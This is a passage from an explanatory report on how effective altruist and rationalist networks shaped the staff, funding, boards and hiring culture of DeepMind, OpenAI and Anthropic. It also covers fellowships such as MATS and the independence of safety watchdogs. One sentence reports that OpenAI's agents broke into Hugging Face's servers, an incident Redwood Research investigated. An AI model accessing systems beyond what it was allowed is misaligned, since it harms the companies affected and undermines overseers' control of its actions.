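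Many of the best-equipped safety jobs, however, are at companies whose main business is making AI more powerful. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, which 80,000 Hours published in 2023 and heavily revised in August 2024, answers "it's complicated". It favours jobs in alignment research, security against model theft, and some kinds of policy work. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs, including sales, design, human resources and research that makes models more capable, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to be enthusiastic about helping it succeed. It argues that all of these jobs help the company move faster and leave everyone less time to prepare.

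A common reply is that the company would otherwise hire somebody else. 80,000 Hours does not find this convincing, since a company that offers someone a job probably expects that person to do it better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. One of the experts the charity consulted anonymously had a better defence, which was that one more researcher speeds up the field very little but gains skills and contacts that could matter much more to safety later. The expert put the speed-up at perhaps 1/6,000, because about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in this argument but is wary of it, because people could use it to excuse almost anything. The estimate also assumes that all researchers contribute equally, and those whom frontier companies compete to hire probably contribute well above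 the average.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at leading AI companies. In June 2023, the summary of its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed as advantages that "many roles" had high potential to reduce risk and that an employee might shape the company's approach to governance. The revised version refers to "some roles" and warns that hoping to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events over the intervening year had made the charity more concerned.

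Most of the events it lists were at OpenAI. The board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned after staff threatened to leave. Several senior safety researchers then resigned over a lack of support. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing employees promise not to criticise the company.

Some effective altruists wanted the charity to go much further. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at AI companies on its job board, including some that look like lobbying or engineering support. After the OpenAI resignations, other forum users called on 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. The person who runs the board replied that a listing is not an endorsement, and that the board now carried only OpenAI's security and direct safety jobs.

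The central dispute is whether safety work at a company makes the world safer if the company can also use it to build better products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers developed it to make models easier to control, but it also helped turn them into popular chatbots. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique has arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. Its critics think the extra time from slower progress is worth more than anything the companies are likely to discover. People's views depend partly on whether they expect catastrophe by default.

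80,000 Hours also discloses a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers choosing between a job at Anthropic and a campaign to stop the company should know about this conflict, though nothing suggests that it determined the charity's advice, which is to avoid most jobs at both companies.

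### Why the field trained its own researchers

Field-builders say they set up their own training because universities offered too little. This is hard to dispute for the 2010s. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics saw alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Few professors could supervise the work, and federal agencies were reluctant to fund it. Universities still had enough computing power, because they could train a language model on a handful of chips, whereas a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000.

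Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and government institutes also hire for it. But by the time computer science departments became interested, fellowships outside the universities already had mentors, offices and alumni in the places where graduates wanted to work. A small group of donors close to effective altruism pays for much of this training.

The best-known fellowship is MATS, a twelve-week programme based mainly in Berkeley and London. It matches early-career researchers with mentors, some of whom work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the winter of 2023–24 it had 63 fellows. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and roughly 120, or one in eighteen, received offers. By the time Transformer compared MATS's admission rate to Harvard's, applications had risen about twentyfold in three years.

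MATS pays its fellows, so they don't have to be rich to take part. In summer 2026 each one received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, or about $3.2 million for 120 people, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. For winter 2027 MATS is offering more, with a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical subjects. A technical fellow could receive around $60,000 in total over the twelve weeks. Fellows can also apply to stay for another six to twelve months, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed.

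### Where the fellows go

MATS has 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. When it had 446 alumni, it put the figure at about 80%. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and also found that around 80% worked in AI safety. The true share may be lower, because Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and people who leave the field are less likely to list an old fellowship on their profiles.

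Trainees often take a while to find their first job. MATS reports that 61% of one 2024 cohort were working full-time on AI safety five months after finishing an extended programme in London and Berkeley. A third were doing independent research, which usually means living on a grant without an employer.

The number of fellows who join frontier companies is harder to establish. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647, or 4.5%, worked at one outside its safety teams. This excludes safety jobs, which are the ones fellowships mainly prepare people for. Clay also found that most of those still in AI safety worked for non-profits, which roughly limits how large the share at companies could be. Anthropic's own fellowship is a more direct route. According to Longterm Wiki, over 40% of its fellows go on to full-time jobs.

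The fellowships can supply a large part of a safety team, but most of the people who build and sell the models must have arrived by other routes. MATS has had 631 fellows in total, while Anthropic alone has thousands of employees, so the fellows would be a minority there even if all of them had joined.

A small number of people can still have a large influence, because those who get jobs come back to train others. Nina Panickssery joined MATS in summer 2023, with Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as mentor, and wrote a prize-winning paper on steering a language model. Panickssery then became a research scientist at Anthropic and has since mentored several groups of fellows. Each round of mentoring gives newcomers a contact inside the company and lets the company observe possible recruits closely.

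Conferences also supply staff, and do so faster. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for the San Francisco conference in early 2026. The recruiters' registration suggests that Anthropic hoped to hire there, but nobody has published how many people it hired as a result or what its interviewers asked them.

Knowing an applicant helps employers even when they don't care what the applicant believes. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". Hiring acquaintances saves time, but it also favours people who already go to the same conferences as employers.

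### Selection or persuasion

If nearly all of a fellowship's graduates fear superintelligence, placement figures cannot show whether the fellowship persuaded them or admitted people who were already afraid. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, leans towards persuasion. He told Hendrix that money from these movements creates a "funnel" that pulls scientists and policy people into a very specific ideology.

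A programme with 100 fellows, 75 of whom later work in AI safety, would publish a figure of 75% regardless of how many would have done so anyway. It would have added five people to the field if 70 of them would have entered it without the programme, and 55 if only 20 would have. Even the larger effect would be on careers rather than beliefs, since a fellow could arrive already very afraid of AI and learn only how to get a job.

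At MATS, selection seems to explain a lot. For its summer 2026 empirical track, half of an applicant's score was for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. MATS then multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the projects directly, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose that two people both score 80 on everything. The one with directly relevant experience keeps the 80, while the one from a distant field gets

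0.5 × 0.6 × 80 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64

This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, and MATS says it welcomes researchers with no background in machine learning. But the formula favours people who have already done related work, many of whom presumably had a reason to care about it.

Fellows' own accounts also suggest that some needed little persuading to work on alignment. In a survey that allowed more than one answer, 24% of the MATS winter 2023–24 cohort said they would otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they would have taken a job at a technology company outside alignment. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, similarly wrote on the EA Forum that the realistic alternative was for junior researchers to find their own funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

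In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, the benefits named most often were technical skill (32 mentions), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A change of mind about AI was not among the leading answers. This is only weak evidence that beliefs stayed the same, because the survey was about careers and, as MATS acknowledges, attracted the more engaged and successful alumni.

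Persuasion is more plausible earlier on the route. Many LessWrong users first came to the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and few people read that because they are worried about superintelligence. Student groups may also change minds, but *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written for people who run such groups, warns that members may skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Personal contact also seems to help. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who runs online programmes, noticed that people in its case studies had often changed direction after someone at a workshop encouraged them to work on a particular problem.

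Recruitment can become an end in itself. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post on field-building, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that someone who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact. But if everyone followed this argument, nobody would be left to do the research.

Some people take part without being worried or persuaded. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get out of teaching for a semester and saw it as just another grant. She also kept meeting people wearing effective altruist T-shirts or similar items who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Such people add to the field's size and output, and an outsider could easily mistake them for believers.

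MATS could test its own effect better than anyone has so far by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. It scores its applicants, so it could identify both groups, which should be much alike in talent and motivation. If most of the near misses work in AI safety two years later, the fellowship mainly selects people who would have entered the field anyway. To learn whether the fellowship changes beliefs, MATS would also have to ask both groups for their p(doom) when they apply and again after the programme.

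## The funders, founders and directors who linked the movements to the companies

Fellowships and student groups supply mostly junior staff, but effective altruists and rationalists had reached the top of the AI industry before most of those programmes existed. A few people made the early links by introducing founders to investors, putting in their own money and sitting on boards. Some of them shared a house or married into the same family.

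### DeepMind

In August 2010 the researchers Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. The LessWrong post *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists their talks alongside one by Yudkowsky. Hassabis proposed a route to AGI that combined neuroscience with machine learning, and Legg discussed how to measure intelligence. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman that year.

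Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor, according to a New York Times opinion piece by a Georgetown computer science professor that Ara (2026) republished. The introduction was probably the most valuable help anyone in the rationalist community gave the company, since few investors in 2010 wanted to fund AGI research.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, had come to worry about AI through Yudkowsky's writing. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. It missed the first round, as Tallinn pointed out in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, though people often name him and Thiel as the original backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, which would make his share worth around £4 million. Tallinn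 also sat on the board, where he could raise his worries, but his stake was too small to give him control of the company.

In 2011 Legg told a LessWrong user that AI was his number one risk for the century, a concern he did not get from investors. He and Hassabis already had their own research programme when they met Thiel. The rationalists gave them an audience and an introduction to him.

### OpenAI and the 2017 grant

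OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of superintelligence. In February 2015, ten months before the launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a second post he thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, among others, for reading his drafts. Elon Musk, another founder, had already been warning publicly about AI.

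According to Ara, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and current president, led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, although Yudkowsky wants the world to stop building it.

The movements' first large formal tie to OpenAI came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant, paid at $10 million a year, in *OpenAI general support* (2017). Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems.

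OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this far bigger arrangement in reply. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that AI might transform the world within 20 years, that a few companies would then matter far more than any charity, and that it was worth being close to one of them beforehand. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were companies of this kind.

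Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", but the two organisations had not always agreed. OpenAI had launched with a promise to distribute AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a mistake, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreements, though it expected new ones.

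At the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which companies led the field. An outside reader in 2017 would have had good reason to want a second opinion, although the advisers' judgment of OpenAI turned out to be right.

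Effective altruists still argue about whether the grant did harm by speeding up OpenAI. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. The commenter thought the most likely difference was that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019.

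Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With no other money, a $30 million grant would give OpenAI a 26% chance. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, 30 more would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it had the full $1 billion that its first backers had pledged, the grant would make almost no difference. OpenAI has since put total donations to its nonprofit at about $130 million, so the middle case looks closest. The 1% chance per draw is invented, and other donors might have given the money instead. Still, the grant was substantial, at nearly a quarter of all donations to OpenAI.

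The effect of the board seat is even harder to measure. The commenter who had talked to Karnofsky said he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, which may well have mattered. But OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft while he was a director. He left the board in 2021.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many people immediately blamed effective altruism, and there was some basis for this. Director Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and another director, Tasha McCauley, sat on the board of a British charity that housed several effective altruist organisations. The board's second choice of interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, was so active among rationalists that Yudkowsky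 named a character in his Harry Potter fan fiction after him.

But the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, and removing Altman took four votes. Toner and McCauley needed the votes of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Neither had a role in the movement. Sutskever had written the other directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

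The directors' own explanations were mostly about honesty. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors in order to push her off the board. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had complained to the board of "a toxic culture of lying". A law firm that reviewed the decision for OpenAI's new board concluded that the directors had acted because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

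The journalist Cade Metz, quoted by Ara, gave more weight to ideology. He wrote that board members with ties to the rationalist movement said they couldn't trust Altman to build AI for the benefit of humanity. This is compatible with the directors' account. A chief executive who misleads the board is much more frightening to a director who thinks the company's product could kill everyone, and that fear may have made the directors less tolerant of dishonesty. But their specific complaints would also have worried a board with no interest in superintelligence.

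The outcome is the best evidence of how much power the movement had. Directors with ties to effective altruism helped dismiss Altman as chief executive, which the board had clear legal authority to do. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

### What Dario Amodei read, and why he left OpenAI

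Amodei came across the idea of superintelligence long before he worked on AI. He told the Financial Times, in an interview that Búsqueda published in Spanish, that his interest began in 2005 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil argued that exponential growth in computing power would eventually lead to human-level AI. Amodei said he wouldn't endorse all of the book and that some of it was closer to science fiction.

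According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*, which summarizes a November 2026 New York Times report, Amodei, while a doctoral student at Princeton, followed the blogs Accelerating Future and Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky was then writing. In 2007 Amodei told a friend that the singularity would come by 2040 and that people would gradually merge with machines. He also pressed his sister and friends to attend conferences on the subject.

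Kurzweil was an optimist, and his book supports the belief that superintelligence is coming. The blogs then added the belief that it could destroy humanity. Amodei seems to have kept both beliefs, and he still describes the benefits of AI as forcefully as the dangers. However, reading a blog does not make someone a follower, and many people who read Overcoming Bias did not start an AI company.

Amodei's interest in charity is about as old. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, remembers sharing a car with him to a fellowship event when both were doctoral students. They spent the drive discussing how to investigate which causes do the most good, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

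In late 2020 Amodei, Kaplan and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in early 2021 they founded Anthropic. The usual explanation is that they thought OpenAI was not taking alignment seriously enough. One founder has said, with some embarrassment, that he never wanted to start a company but felt a duty to make sure AI was developed safely. Amodei told the Financial Times that he felt the same.

Amodei also distrusted Altman and had long feared that Altman would end up controlling the most powerful AI, according to a profile that The Information published in August 2026 and 凤凰网 translated into Chinese as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Some of his staff at Anthropic joke about how preoccupied he is with Altman. At OpenAI, he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed them out on paper. He pushed for reviews of whether publishing research would be dangerous while OpenAI was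 still encouraging staff to share it, and he made much of his team's code and many of its chat channels private. Before OpenAI started training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, which delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months.

Amodei has since said in an interview that he left because he could not trust OpenAI's leaders, and he complained of dishonesty. Fear of AI and distrust of a rival are hard to separate here. People who expect superintelligence will care a great deal about who controls it, and they may find it easier to believe that a boss is endangering the world if they already dislike him. The founders may also have wanted to run their own company. None of the accounts rules this out, and most come from people with a side in the dispute.

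### Who paid for Anthropic

Anthropic's early investors were much closer to effective altruism than those of any other frontier company. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested early. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in 2022. FTX collapsed later that year, and its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

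Tallinn was glad that a company focused on safety existed, but he was uneasy from the start. He described founding another AI company as "proliferation" and wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. No leading company, including Anthropic, announced a pause. In October 2025 he signed another letter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Forbes put his fortune at more than $20 billion after Anthropic's stock market listing.

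Tallinn's investments gave him access to the founders and made him rich, but they did not let him stop the founders, so he had to ask in an open letter. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried are less clear cases because neither publicly asked Anthropic to do something it refused to do.

Seven of Anthropic's founders control the company by jointly directing a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on important matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which is based on a draft of the company's prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, also has a role in governing the company, but the founders and employees can together overrule it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The investors' philosophy therefore matters less at Anthropic than the founders' does. If effective altruism has power there, it is because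 people with some of its beliefs run the company, and they can change their minds without the movement's approval.

### What the founders say about effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders now distance themselves from the movement. Amodei says he is not part of it. His sister Daniela, the company's president, told Wired in March 2025: "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." She added that the term seemed a bit outdated to her.

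Their history suggests that this understates their ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei later married Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. According to Transformer, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, was once married to MacAskill. Askell, Dario Amodei and the co-founder Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Ben Mann, whom Transformer also describes as a co-founder, published a post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

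After Bankman-Fried's conviction, the Amodeis had an obvious reason to avoid the effective altruist label, but they may also be telling the truth about what they identify with. A person can give to effective charities without wanting to answer for everything other effective altruists do. Still, the record does not support the idea that Anthropic's leaders have only a distant connection to effective altruism.

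Marriages and old friendships show that these people could easily contact each other, and probably that they picked up the same arguments and vocabulary. The 2017 grant shows that such ties could also help to secure funding. But they do not show that Karnofsky told the Amodeis what to do, or the reverse. Open Philanthropy's closest personal ties at OpenAI were to people who left less than four years after the grant.

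### The founders' and employees' money

For most of this history, effective altruist donors funded both the companies and the charities that worried about them. The companies' staff are now starting to give far larger amounts to the charities.

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy is part of how the founders think the company should be run. In February 2026, with Anthropic valued at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledges at roughly $37.8 billion. The company listed its shares on November 19 at $83 each. The founders own about 1.69 billion of them, so the promise was worth

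0.8 × 1.69 billion × $83 ≈ $112 billion

The shares then rose, and 世界新聞網's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* put the figure at about $150 billion. It also reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. They could give the money away without losing control, since each founder can keep a say over the special share by keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing.

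Employees have also pledged shares, which Anthropic matches three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives estimates by the technology site TechCrunch that, together with the founders' pledge, roughly indicate the scale of the possible donations.

| Source of money | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
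|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | The founders |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of its shares | $80 billion | The company |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | The employees |
| Anthropic's additions to those pledges | $53 billion | The additions follow the employees' gifts |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. Employees' pledges and the company's additions alone come to $76 billion, more than nine times as much. These sums could shrink quickly, because they are mostly shares in one company in a volatile industry, and employees may not keep their promises.

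Much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that most of it would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, which include malaria charities and animal welfare groups. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected more money for such work. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

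### Whether the watchdogs can stay independent

AI safety groups are still likely to receive a lot of money, and some of them exist to check the companies' work. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to recommend that outside bodies review companies' safety claims, and required that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted as a difficulty on LessWrong that many of Anthropic's employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

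Such a reviewer would own no Anthropic shares and could pass a simple conflict-of-interest test, but its budget might depend on people who do own them. Even if nobody made a threat, the reviewer could see that a damning report might annoy these donors and lower the value of their gifts.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. The nonprofit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and argues that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public.

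The most widely read accusation concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately depends on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and therefore reviews the company too favorably. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the claim without checking it. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, although they give it extensive free access to their models. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit.

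His reply answers the charge of personal profit, but not the worry that the budgets of METR's funders may rise and fall with Anthropic's value. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $12 billion at the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation. Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up to give away his Facebook fortune, reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available filing. It could therefore support METR for many years even if Anthropic's shares became worthless. But if Forbes's upper estimate is right, more than half of the couple's charitable money may now be in Anthropic shares. None of this shows that METR has softened a report. To show that, Bass would need an example of a finding that METR left out or toned down.

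A less visible risk is that donors will decide which critics get enough money to keep working. One EA Forum user quoted by Transformer expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt frontier AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. But a funder can also turn down a campaign because it thinks the campaign won't work, so one refusal is weak evidence. A pattern across many donors would be better evidence, but it may not be visible yet because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

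## How the beliefs are kept up inside the companies

Anthropic's seven founders knew one another well and broadly agreed about the dangers of AI before they started the company. By late 2026 the company had about 5,300 employees, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, and only a small share of them can have come through the fellowships. If the rest share the founders' fears, either Anthropic tends to hire people who already have them or people acquire them at work.

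Outsiders know about this mainly from journalists and former staff. One of the most detailed accounts is "Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future", which Nitasha Tiku published in The Washington Post in November 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes much of it. Tiku interviewed more than a dozen people who knew Anthropic's culture, including several current and former employees. Some would not give their names because they feared retaliation, so readers cannot judge how typical they are.

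### The culture interview

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that all Anthropic candidates have a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. Former employees told Tiku that even candidates for back-office and policy jobs had this interview, and an archived copy of the company's careers page from 2022 supports their account.

The interview at Anthropic starts casually and moves on to ethical dilemmas the candidate has faced at work. Interviewers also ask how seriously the candidate takes the threat from AI, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが求めるのは、型破りな人材と知的独立性*. A former recruiter said a low mark often means rejection.

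One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. A writer on Blind, a site where employees post anonymously, said they had admitted in their interview that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees said the interview did not include this question in the past. Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, so Anthropic may have added the question because it was attracting more people motivated by money.

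Daniela Amodei denies that the interview looks for any particular belief. HeadTopics quotes her as saying that interviewers ask about an unusual belief the candidate holds and how they stood by it when that was uncomfortable. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports that Anthropic also expects candidates to think critically about the company. However, Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, which summarizes Tiku's article, reports that one candidate said the company asked them to read Dario Amodei's essays on the good and bad futures AI could bring.

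These accounts can be reconciled. An interviewer can welcome disagreement about how to make AI safe and still give a low rating to a candidate who thinks the danger is imaginary, because that person will struggle to sound sincere about giving up a large sum to avoid it. None of the reported questions supports Znews's stronger claim that Anthropic chooses staff for absolute agreement with Amodei's vision.

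Candidates can also buy interview coaching from current OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who provide it anonymously. Those who do spend an average of $4,600, for jobs that pay up to $850,000 a year before shares. Because candidates can practise, the interview is a better test of whether they know Anthropic's values than of whether they share them.

### Essays, memos and talks

Amodei talks to the whole company twice a month about AI, politics, war and human society, working from a long, untidy document, according to 凤凰网. Staff jokingly call these talks "Dario Vision Quests". He also writes long memos on Slack. In a 2022 internal memo, he estimated the chance that AI would ruin humanity. Employees receive bound copies of his 14,000-word essay on the promise of AI, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal profile.

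Tiku reported that all this has made certain beliefs seem obvious and urgent inside Anthropic: that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. A committed effective altruist could reject what Amodei says about China and Claude. Anthropic has therefore developed its own set of beliefs, and not everything its staff say can be traced back to the movements.

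The beliefs also affect what people work on. Amodei has had Anthropic's economists model how the "singularity", meaning runaway progress in AI, would affect American GDP and unemployment. An economist who spends months on such a model has to take its premise seriously while working on it.

None of this shows that the talks change minds. Many chief executives address their staff regularly, and people who chose to work at Anthropic probably agreed with much of the message already. Some outsiders who dealt with the company noticed that employees often repeated Amodei's positions. He may have persuaded them, or they may have been careful in front of strangers.

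### Housemates and colleagues

More than half of Anthropic's founding team lived at some point in the group house that the Amodeis shared with Holden Karnofsky in the Glen Park area of San Francisco. People who live together can talk about AI risk every evening, and they find it harder to part ways. Anthropic's 17 longest-serving employees all still worked there when Dario Amodei spoke to the Financial Times, according to Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*.

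In companies with thousands of employees, office life can do more than a shared house to keep up these beliefs. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) describes working at Anthropic between October 2022 and May 2023. He held a junior role, wrote from memory and gives only the gist of conversations, but he is one of the few former employees to describe daily life there under his own name.

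At lunch one day, someone said they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. Vendrov's teammate disagreed, saying that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on. Everyone at the table evidently knew the expected view, but the teammate could contradict it, apparently with no consequence beyond the awkward pause.

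Staff heard the same message when money came up. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He agreed, unsure whether the job depended on his answer. When the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that they were not there to get rich and that he would have preferred rice and beans.

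Vendrov found the company's leaders very responsive to criticism. He doubted that its alignment methods would work on much more capable systems, and he disliked how much effort went into products such as automated customer support. But he kept losing the arguments, and he took this as a reason to work harder and find better evidence. Open debate can preserve a belief because a newcomer who argues with people who have rehearsed the subject for ten years will usually lose, even if the newcomer is right.

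In NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, a columnist writes that former employees found it hard to contradict Anthropic's view of existential risk when talking with colleagues. The columnist does not name the former employees or say how many there were.

### Dilution by growth

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. About forty people worked in Vendrov's office when he started. Even if they had all stayed, they would now be less than 1% of the staff.

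Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, all anonymous, told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center and wanted AI companies to compete on safety. Amodei has described the challenge as growing very fast without diluting the commitment to the mission.

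Growth can dilute a culture even if the company never relaxes its hiring standards. Suppose that 30% of applicants are strongly committed to the mission, and that the culture interview passes 80% of them but only 30% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, 240 committed people and 210 others would pass, so

240 / (240 + 210) ≈ 53%

of those who pass would be committed. If fame and high pay then attract so many other people that only 10% of applicants are committed, the same interview would pass 80 committed people and 270 others, and the committed share would fall to 23%. If coaching also raised the pass rate of the uncommitted from 30% to 50%, it would fall to 15%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic has certainly become richer and more famous, and the coaching exists.

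VandeHei and Allen reported that Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who spoke publicly about extinction in September 2026, said AI developers are generally more concerned the more senior they are. This could be because senior people have often been in the field since it was small and mostly worried, while people who joined later tend to be less worried. Companies may also promote people who take the danger seriously, or senior staff may see alarming results that junior staff never see. Marks gave no figures to distinguish between these explanations.

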